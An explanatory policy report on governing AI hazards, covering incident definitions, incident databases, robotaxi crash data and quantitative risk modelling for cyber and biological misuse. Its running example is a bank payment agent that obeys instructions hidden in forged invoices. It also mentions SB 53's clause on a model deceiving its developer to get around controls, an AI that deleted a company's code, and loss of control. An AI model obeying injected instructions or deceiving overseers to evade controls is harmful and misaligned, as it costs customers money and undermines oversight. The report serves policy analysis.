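# Governing AI hazards: how harms are identified, what other sectors teach, and how government action is evaluated

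## What is an AI hazard, and who can act on it?

An AI hazard is something about an AI system, or how people use it, that could plausibly lead to harm. A hazard can be a flaw in a model, a permission that an operator grants it, or a use that its makers never planned for. Governing AI hazards means finding them, deciding which rules should bind the companies that build and run the systems, and checking later whether those rules reduced the harm.

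In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards, still called "AI incident" an emerging term. Some harms have already happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists a $25.6 million fraud committed with the help of AI and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. Other harms are still forecasts, such as an AI-designed weapon or a system that its operators can no longer control. Governments have to decide how to handle both, often with rules borrowed from medicine, nuclear power, aviation and finance. They will struggle to compare what they learn unless they agree on what to count.

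### Five terms and one payment agent

Safety engineers already have a settled vocabulary. A standard source is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

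AI requires a wider definition of harm. The OECD paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) adds disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and breaches of labour and intellectual property law. It also counts psychological harm as harm to health, and financial loss as harm to property.

A hypothetical example shows how the terms relate. A bank sets up an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write text. The agent reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from the accounts of the bank's business customers.

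Nobody has lost any money yet, but the agent's design is a hazard. The agent can pay any amount to a new recipient without a person's approval, and it sometimes obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in an invoice.

Then a fraudster sends a forged invoice with a hidden instruction to pay £80,000 into a new account. The agent sends the money, but the payment bounces because the fraudster's bank has already closed the account. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

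A week later another forged invoice arrives, the receiving account is open, and the customer loses £80,000. This is an AI incident, an event in which the development or use of an AI system has led to actual harm. The harm is the lost money and anything that follows from the loss, such as wages the customer can no longer pay. If the same trick works on forty customers, the bank could count one incident or forty. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists how to count such cases among the questions the field has not settled.

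Risk needs numbers. The ISO/IEC guide breaks the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. Suppose the agent handles a million invoices a year, one in 50,000 carries a forged instruction, and the agent obeys one in four of those. It then makes five fraudulent payments a year. Suppose also that the bank's fraud desk stops two of the five, one bounces, and two go through at £80,000 each. The expected loss is:

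1,000,000 × 1/50,000 × 1/4 × 2/5 × £80,000 = £160,000 a year

The bank can act on most of these factors. A cap on payments to new recipients reduces the £80,000, and a better fraud desk reduces the two-fifths. Removing the agent's ability to make payments eliminates the hazard itself. The ISO/IEC guide ranks that kind of design change above guards and warnings, because guards can fail and users may not follow instructions.

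The expected loss also doesn't distinguish small, regular losses from rare, large ones. A bank that loses £160,000 every year has the same average loss as a bank with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing £160 million, but a supervisor would worry about them in quite different ways.

### Two meanings of "hazard"

Engineers define a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The ISO/IEC guide has separate terms for a hazardous event, which can cause harm, and a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to one or more hazards. Perset and Aranda define an AI hazard as "an event, circumstance or series of events" that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Their term covers all three of these concepts and also includes near misses.

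*Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition* (Perset, Aranda and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier scale that ran from hazard through near miss and incident to severe incident. The OECD's experts dropped "near miss" as a separate step because they saw no objective way to tell when a hazard had come close to causing harm.

An earlier draft defined a near miss as an event in which circumstance, not safety measures, prevented harm. By that definition, the bounced payment is a near miss, but the two payments that the fraud desk stopped are not. Wei and Heim count any event that could have caused harm but did not, whatever prevented it, so by their definition all three payments are near misses.

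The OECD definition still keeps some of the engineering sense of "hazard". It uses the broad word "circumstance", and Perset and Aranda add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context. The agent's unlimited payment permission could therefore count as a hazard under either definition.

The difference between an event and a design flaw matters when someone builds a reporting system. A form for recording what happened and when will tend to miss design flaws, because a flaw has no date or witness until somebody looks for it. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws its cases from clusters of news articles, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Journalists seldom write about flaws that haven't led to an event, such as a payment permission that nobody has abused yet.

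Putting near misses and flaws in one category also loses information. At the invented bank, a supervisor who hears only about harm learns of two events a year. A supervisor who also hears about near misses, as defined by Wei and Heim's test, learns of five and can see how much of the protection comes from the fraud desk and how much from luck. A known flaw shows how harm could happen but not how often, so a total that adds flaws to near misses is hard to interpret.

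Wei and Heim instead separate issues, which are conditions of a system and its surroundings, from incidents, which are events, and they count near misses as incidents. This division seems better for reporting, since flaws and events can then go through separate channels. However, it leaves the boundary of "near miss" as unclear as before, and it departs from the narrower and more common policy usage, in which an incident requires actual harm.

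Public databases disagree about whether a near miss counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, which is built from volunteer submissions, defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event", while the OECD monitor files hazards separately from incidents. The bounced payment would be an incident in the first and a hazard in the second, so their totals measure different things.

Legislators have faced the same choice. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, covered any incident that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm. The adopted Act leaves out near misses and covers only incidents and malfunctions that do lead to serious harm. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most of its definition of a "critical safety incident" requires death, injury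 or a catastrophe, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that one clause can apply before any harm occurs. That clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 would not cover the bank's customer, because a stolen £80,000 meets no part of that definition. Coverage under the AI Act would depend on whether the agent belongs to a class of systems the Act treats as high-risk, and on whether the loss amounts to serious harm to property.

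### "Immediate" and "long-term" harm

People often sort AI harms into immediate ones, such as biased decisions, privacy violations and fraud, and long-term ones, usually meaning the dangers of much more capable systems. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers combine four dimensions when they use such labels. Two concern time, namely how advanced the AI system is and how far off its effects on society are. The other two are how certain an effect is and how extreme it would be. Perset and Aranda likewise list timeframe and severity as separate dimensions of harm, along with whether the harm has materialised and whether it is reversible.

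The payment agent shows that a hazard's timing, likelihood and severity can vary independently. Theft by forged invoice is happening now, is close to certain to recur, and is modest in size. If fifty banks ran agents on the same model, one well-made hidden instruction could set off fraudulent payments at all of them in an afternoon. Such an attack would be severe and could happen next month, but nobody knows how likely it is. A bank that relies on the agent is also fairly likely to gradually lose the staff who know how to run payments by hand, which would make any later failure harder to repair. "Immediate" describes the thefts well enough, and "long-term" describes the loss of staff, but neither label fits the attack on fifty banks, which could happen soon and would have the severity associated with long-term hazards.

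Many specialists think AI could cause severe harm soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. It gave the highest-rated risk, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, a 21.5% chance.

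In these figures, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and the financial threshold is surely easier to reach. The researchers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. The percentages are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but better evidence that a large group of experts sees severe harm as possible within a normal planning period.

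Mixing the questions also leads people to argue past each other. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. The two actually disagreed about how important and tractable the problem is today. Mixing the questions also leads people to overlook slow harms from existing systems, such as inequalities that present-day algorithms could entrench for decades.

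The three questions matter to a regulator for different reasons. Timing determines how long it has to prepare. Certainty bears on whether to gather more evidence before acting, and severity on whether it can accept a first accident and learn from it.

### Who can act, as of December 2026

Only China and the European Union had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, by Wei and Heim's count. Three US states have since passed laws on frontier developers. California's has been in force since January 2026 and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois then passed what the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

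The US federal government has so far relied on AI developers to cooperate voluntarily. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets it examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release, but only if the developer agrees, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord six AI companies signed with the White House in September is also voluntary.

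| Body | What it can do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (AI Act) | Require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents; fine companies and order systems off the market | Yes, with duties starting in stages |
| California (SB 53) | Require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and large ones to publish safety frameworks | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents | Yes, from 1 January 2027 |
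| Illinois (SB 315) | Require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028 | Yes, from the start of 2027 |
| White House AI task force | Agree deadlines with the six companies in the accord, including one for hiring outside auditors | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test models by agreement with developers and publish research | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Test models under voluntary agreements and help to develop standards | No |
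| OECD | Publish shared definitions and a reporting framework, and run a public incident monitor | No |

A presidential order (Federal Register, 2025) set up an AI Litigation Task Force under the Attorney General as part of an effort to check state AI laws that the administration considers excessive. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the three laws stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) presents the OECD's framework as a complement to national reporting rules.

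Any of these bodies that takes on a case like the payment agent has three tasks. First, it has to find the hazard, preferably before a fraudster does. Second, it has to choose a rule, such as a cap on payments, approval before launch, an outside audit or a duty to report near misses. Most of these options come from industries whose products behave differently from AI. Third, it has to check whether the rule worked by comparing customers' losses under the rule with what they would have lost without it.

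## How do authorities learn which AI harms are already happening?

Most public evidence of AI harm comes from news stories collected in incident databases. Authorities can also use reports that people submit directly, figures from police and online platforms, surveys of the public, and records from regulated sectors such as road transport. Some laws also require companies to report incidents, but only the most serious ones.

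### Databases built from news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same story into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then sort the individual articles in the same way, and each event gets the label that most of its articles received. Another model uses three of the articles to record the type of harm, the severity and the country.

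The OECD does not verify the stories, and the models sometimes misapply its definitions. One OECD entry concerns a scammer who used an AI-generated image to ask an elderly man for money, but someone stopped the scam in time. The AI-written explanation describes the harm as "narrowly averted" but labels the case an incident, although it was a hazard under the OECD's definition.

People do more of the sorting at the AI Incident Database, where editors attach each submitted news report to a numbered incident. Under the database's guide, editors should check that the report describes a specific event and that the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without AI.

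Neither database can include a harm that no journalist or volunteer noticed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes several conditions that must be met before a harm is recorded. For example, somebody has to recognise that AI was involved and then tell someone who will report it. Its example of a harm that would probably never be recorded is a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No resident can afford to bring a case, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model.

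The losses at each filter multiply. Suppose half the victims of some harm realise that AI was involved, a fifth of those tell a journalist, and journalists cover one in twenty of the cases they hear about. The database then receives one case in 200. Another harm that was twice as likely to pass each filter would look eight times as common in the database, even if both harms were equally common.

Research has found such gaps in the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking firms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined records of 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which contains a child's own account. It concluded that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are probably under-counted because they rarely produce an event to report.

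### The OECD's reporting form

A standard form could collect cases that journalists miss. The framework by Perset and colleagues has 29 questions that anyone may answer, including regulators, users, victims and the company that built the system. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the submitter, the severity, the type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The OECD is still building the public submission process.

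The date, country and system name are optional, so a regulator could receive a valid report and not know when or where the harm happened, or which product was involved, unless the submitter gives these details in the description.

The person who submits the form also classifies the case. The choices for the link between the AI and the harm include direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act and human error. A victim and a developer could easily choose different answers for the same event. The form records how widely an organisation has deployed the system, from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries, but not how many people use it or how often, so even a complete set of forms would not give a rate of harm.

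### Police, platforms and surveys

Crime statistics include many victims who never appear in a newspaper, but a total for a type of crime does not show how often AI was involved. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a woman who lost €830,000 to fraudsters who used deepfake videos and AI-generated images to pose as the actor Brad Pitt. It also notes that France recorded more than 130,000 online scams in 2023, 8% more than the year before, but these figures do not show how many of the scams used AI.

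Online platforms report what their own staff and software find. They send suspected child sexual abuse material, for example, to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which builds an index of AI incidents partly from these figures, warns that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection. A platform's count can therefore rise while its service gets safer. Counts of complaints under the European Union's Digital Services Act can also include the same item more than once, because several users may complain about it.

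Surveys can reach people who told neither the police nor a journalist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), whose advisory panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries, cites a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries. About 350 respondents (2.2%) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. By comparison, the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents of all kinds between May and July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

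Surveys rely on respondents to classify their own experiences. Some victims do not know that the images exist, and other people may wrongly suspect that they do. Surveys are also poorly suited to harms like those caused by the biased credit-scoring model, since a rejected applicant cannot see how the model treated other applicants.

### Which harms are well established?

Bengio and colleagues treat several harms as well documented. Criminals use AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail, and people use AI tools to make sexual images of others, mostly women and girls, without their consent. Unreliable AI output has contributed to medical misdiagnoses, errors in legal briefs and financial losses. There is also strong evidence that criminal and state-backed groups use AI in cyberattacks.

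The report's figures measure quite different things:

| Harm | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual sexual images | 2.2% of survey respondents in ten countries | People who say they are victims |
| Non-consensual sexual images | 15% of UK adults | People who have seen deepfake pornography |
| Non-consensual sexual images | 96% of deepfake videos online | The share that is pornographic |
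| Impersonation | 80% of cases in one study | How often listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker |
| Unreliable output | 19% of medical questions in one study | Questions that drew a potentially harmful answer |
| Cyberattacks | 77% of the vulnerabilities in one competition | Software flaws that an AI agent found |

Only the 2.2% is an estimate of how many people a harm has reached. The voice study shows that impersonation can work, but not how often criminals attempt it or how much they steal. The medical study does not show how many patients acted on bad advice. The report's evidence ends in December 2025, so these studies tested older models. Bengio and colleagues say that data are still limited on how common and severe these harms are.

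They are more cautious about manipulation. In experiments, AI systems often change people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans do, but outside the laboratory, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. They report no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of lower demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing.

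The 2026 report covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition also discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2026 report leaves to other assessments. The absence of these harms from the table is not evidence that they are small or poorly documented.

### Why raw counts mislead

The number of recorded incidents is growing. The 148 incidents from May to July 2026 were up from 108 in the three months to January, according to an earlier roundup by Atherton. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the database's annual total rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Reports of malicious AI use rose eightfold from 2022.

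Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that part of the rise comes from journalists paying more attention to AI. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that reporters lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine, and that under-reporting is probably now the much larger problem. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD's cases into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can shrink while the harm grows, if another theme attracts more stories.

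Totals also depend on how a database counts. The OECD's methodology page gives its daily average as about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another. Both are several times the AI Incident Database's rate of fewer than two a day. The OECD attaches new articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A fraud could be counted once when the police discover it and again when the case comes to trial. The OECD also changed its sorting method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases, so comparisons across that date are unreliable.

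Other databases have the opposite problem, since one record can stand for a huge number of victims. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 487 records about AI agents, gives a malware campaign one record however many people it affects. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. At that rate, it would make about a hundred times as many images in a day as there are numbered incidents in the AI Incident Database.

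Even a perfect count of incidents would have to be compared with how much people used the systems. Bengio and colleagues report that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in about a year. Recorded incidents grew much more slowly, but this doesn't show that AI is becoming safer per user, because many of the incidents didn't involve ChatGPT, and a weekly user might ask one question or run an agent all day. Wrongful arrests should be compared with the number of facial recognition searches, and bad medical answers with the number of medical questions. No public source in general use records either number.

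### Driverless cars and the missing miles

Road transport is one of the few areas with a usable denominator. Since 2021 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), a presentation on these reports, analysed 1,493 separate crashes.

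The companies classify the crashes themselves, and some learn of more crashes than others. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* points out that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data automatically may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. The order does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size.

Two invented robotaxi companies show why mileage matters:

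| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 400 | 60 |
| Separate crashes, after removing duplicates | 240 | 50 |
| Crashes that a driver would normally report to the police | 50 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 40 million | 4 million |
| Such crashes per million miles | 1.25 | 3.0 |

Company A filed nearly seven times as many reports, but Company B's cars had 2.4 times as many serious crashes per mile.

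Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made this calculation with real reports from 2021 to 2024. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Removing duplicates cut 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

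Only Waymo published enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance, Waymo's rate was between 60% and 75% lower. Its crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because the fleet drove more than four times as far.

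Cruise, a Waymo rival that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 comparable crashes. To match Waymo's rate, Cruise would have needed about 32 million driverless miles, but the researchers had no mileage figures to check whether it had driven that far. In a letter, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require every company to report monthly mileage.

About half of all crashes are never reported to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers, the researchers therefore had to guess which of Waymo's crashes a human driver would have reported. They counted every doubtful case as reportable, which makes the result less favourable to Waymo, so the finding that its cars crash less often seems fairly solid for the cities and years studied.

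The data are much less informative about deaths. At their usual rate, the human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. Waymo had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

Crash rates do not capture some hazards. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) describes a federal inquiry covering nearly 2,900 robotaxis, after reports that they kept illegally passing stopped school buses despite a software fix. A car can do this many times without hitting anyone, but it could eventually kill a child.

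### What the sources show about cause

Crash rates do not explain why one fleet does better than another. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than that of human drivers, but nearly half its cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. Its cars may also have spent more time on slow streets, but there is no data on mileage by speed limit to check this. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor to 10 of the 64 crashes. They relied on written accounts from the reports, nearly all of which had passages blacked out.

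News reports can establish that an event happened and that somebody used an AI system. The OECD gives the example of an Atlanta man who spent ten days in jail after a facial recognition system wrongly linked him to a theft in Louisiana. Investigators cleared him when they noticed a mole on the real suspect's face. The story shows that a false match contributed to the arrest, but not why the software matched the wrong face or why nobody compared the two men sooner.

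Answering such questions requires records that developers and operators usually hold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain only enough information to sort incidents into broad categories. One entry attributes a chatbot's offensive remarks to "distributional bias", which is too vague to help an engineer much in fixing the problem. For the bank's payment agent, an investigator would need the forged invoice, the agent's instructions and a log of its actions. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involved an unidentified developer.

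It is even harder to establish whether AI has increased the total amount of harm. The woman who believed she was talking to Brad Pitt might have fallen for ordinary edited photographs, and an editor applying the AI Incident Database's test has to guess whether she would have. Bengio and colleagues cannot say whether AI has made cyberattacks more frequent or more severe overall, despite strong evidence that attackers use it. Some criminals have replaced an older method with AI, so AI-assisted crimes can increase while the total number of crimes stays the same.

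## How can harms that have not yet happened be estimated?

Analysts can estimate harms that have not yet happened by breaking the path to each possible harm into steps, estimating how likely each step is, and combining the estimates. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used this kind of risk modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how it could work for AI, where the practice is still new.

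### Mapping the path to harm

An analyst identifies a hazard and lists, in causal order, the events that would have to follow before anyone came to harm, including the defences that might stop the chain. The analyst then estimates the probability of each step and the severity of the final harm, combines these estimates, and states how uncertain the result is.

Suppose the hazard is an AI model that can help criminals attack computer networks, and the harm is injury to patients at a hospital. For the patients to be injured, criminals have to get access to the model, choose the hospital and attack it. The hospital's staff then have to fail to contain the attack, and its backup systems have to fail.

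To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from the harm and works backwards to its causes. Patients are harmed only if both containment and the backups fail, so the analyst joins these two causes with an "and". The backups might fail because they are out of date or because nobody has practised using them. Either is enough, so the analyst joins those causes with an "or". The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the harm. Here every combination includes a backup failure, so fully reliable backups would prevent the harm.

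An event tree runs forwards from a single event, such as the start of the attack. It branches on whether the staff contain the attack, and if they do not, it branches again on whether the backups work. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

Multiplying the probabilities of two steps gives the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose half of all attacks hit hospitals with well-funded IT departments, where containment and backups each fail 20% of the time. The other half hit poorly funded hospitals, where each defence fails 60% of the time. Each defence then fails in 40% of attacks overall, and multiplying 40% by 40% gives a 16% chance that both fail. The correct figure is 20%, the average of 4% at the well-funded hospitals (20% × 20%) and 36% at the others (60% × 60%).

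A Bayesian network avoids this mistake. It is a diagram that would show funding as a separate item linked to both defences, and give each defence a different failure probability for each level of funding. The analyst can also update the probabilities during an attack. If containment has failed, the hospital is more likely to be poorly funded, so the chance that its backups will fail rises from 40% to 50%.

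### A worked estimate

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compress the whole path into three steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused | exists) × P(harm | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the probability of harm given that somebody has misused the capability. The numbers below are invented for one hospital over one year, on the assumption that every attacker will use the model if it can help. The 20% comes from the calculation above.

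| Step | Best guess | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can help with such an attack | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Somebody uses it to attack this hospital | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| The attack harms patients | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 0.8% | 0.12% | 3.8% |

Criminals attacked hospitals before AI was available to them, so the model accounts for only part of this risk. Suppose that without AI the hospital would have a 4% chance of an attack each year, and that one attack in eight would harm patients. The baseline risk of an attack that harms patients would then be 0.5% a year.

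The 0.8% covers only the case in which the model can help criminals. There is a 20% chance that it can't, in which case the old 0.5% risk would remain. That adds 20% of 0.5%, or 0.1%, for a total risk of 0.9%. The marginal risk, meaning the risk that the model adds, is 0.9% minus the old 0.5%, or 0.4 percentage points. Among 1,000 such hospitals, one would expect nine harmful attacks a year instead of five.

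The choice of baseline can make a model look safer. According to Bengio and colleagues, some AI companies compare a new model with existing models as well as with other technologies. A developer using its previous model as the baseline could describe an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk as small, although four such releases in a row would add 0.4 percentage points.

Multiplying the estimates compounds their uncertainty. In the low and high columns, no single estimate spans more than a factor of five, but the results run from 0.12% to 3.8%, a factor of more than 30. The three estimates are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest, so analysts often run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are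 unrelated, about nine in ten results will fall between 0.2% and 2%.

Marginal risk is even harder to estimate. The low estimates give a total risk of about 0.3%, below the 0.5% baseline, which would mean the model protects the hospital. The error comes from holding the baseline fixed while lowering the other estimates. A well-defended hospital faces less risk with or without AI, so the analyst has to vary the baseline along with the other estimates.

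For new or rare events, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. This seems sensible for the hospital, where a figure such as 0.83% would imply far more knowledge than anyone has.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a more detailed calculation for cyberattacks. They multiply the number of criminal groups by the number of attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage from each success. They calculate this first without AI and then with it, because AI could change any of the four factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine scenarios. It warns against basing decisions on the results without further validation, because it used language models as estimators, a technique that is still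 experimental.

### Turning test scores into probabilities

Developers and government institutes mostly measure what models can do. Touzet and colleagues call capability scores "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". A high score on a hacking test is evidence that the model can hack, and perhaps that an attack using it would succeed. It does not show how many criminals will use the model, whom they will attack or how good the defences are. For example, if a hospital has reliable backups, even a large rise in the score might add little risk to its patients.

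Scores on one test can also be a poor guide to performance on another. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a hacking contest for high-school students but failed every challenge in a professional one.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to turn benchmark results into risk estimates by consulting cybersecurity experts. They imagined a criminal group attacking a large company and studied one step, the successful creation and use of malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success at 25% without AI.

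The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with the model's help. They first wrote down their estimates, then saw and discussed one another's, and then revised their own. They had 15 minutes per task.

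The researchers concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%.

The experts had worked in two groups, which disagreed considerably. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. The other thought that the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks. On the second-hardest task, the first group's final estimates were 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the second group gave 33%. The average, 48%, is not close to any expert's estimate.

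Those figures come from only five people, because two others left early and the researchers excluded two who misunderstood the question. Some participants also felt pushed to raise their estimates with each task because the tasks were in order of difficulty. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of the actual risk. The disagreement is more informative because it shows what further research would have to settle.

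The researchers recommend uplift studies, which measure how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. They say more puzzles would not settle the question.

### Biological misuse

Uplift studies are especially important in biology, where models already have much relevant knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. It is less clear how much such knowledge would help someone make a weapon, since they would still need equipment, restricted materials and practical skill.

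Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and tested older models. A later study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped participants substantially more than internet access alone. Participants worked on stand-in tasks because a realistic study could break national security laws or weapons treaties.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a language model's help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The models were better than PhD-level experts at helping people fix failed experiments.

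These results raise the estimated likelihood that a dangerous capability exists, which is the first term in Wisakanto and colleagues' formula. They are much weaker evidence of how many people would try to misuse it or how many would succeed. In 2025 several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices, although the developers had not shown that they did.

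Safeguards are much rarer on specialised biological models, such as those that design proteins. One survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found safeguards on only 3% of 375 tools. Researchers have used one such model to design a heavily modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of openly available protein models is an effective safeguard, but that further training may undo it.

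### Cyberattack

Evidence on cyberattacks has changed quickly. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time human experts would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

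The difference matters for planning because task length grows nearly threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, but nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI could not yet carry out a complete cyberattack by itself. A few months later, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, but the tests can also understate what a model can do. AISI found that models solve harder tasks when testers give them more computing power, so a low score may partly reflect a limit on computing power.

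Criminals may also get these capabilities from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, without the developer being able to monitor their use. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

Bengio and colleagues cite two findings on AI and cyberattacks, but neither gives a figure for marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what attackers could do without it. The first is a 92.7% rise in the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware families, though they judge that AI's contribution to the rise was probably secondary. The second is an AI developer's November 2025 report that attackers used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in one intrusion. This shows how much of an attack AI can automate, but not whether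 the attackers would have succeeded without it.

### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This risk would not exist without AI, so there is no baseline risk to subtract when estimating it.

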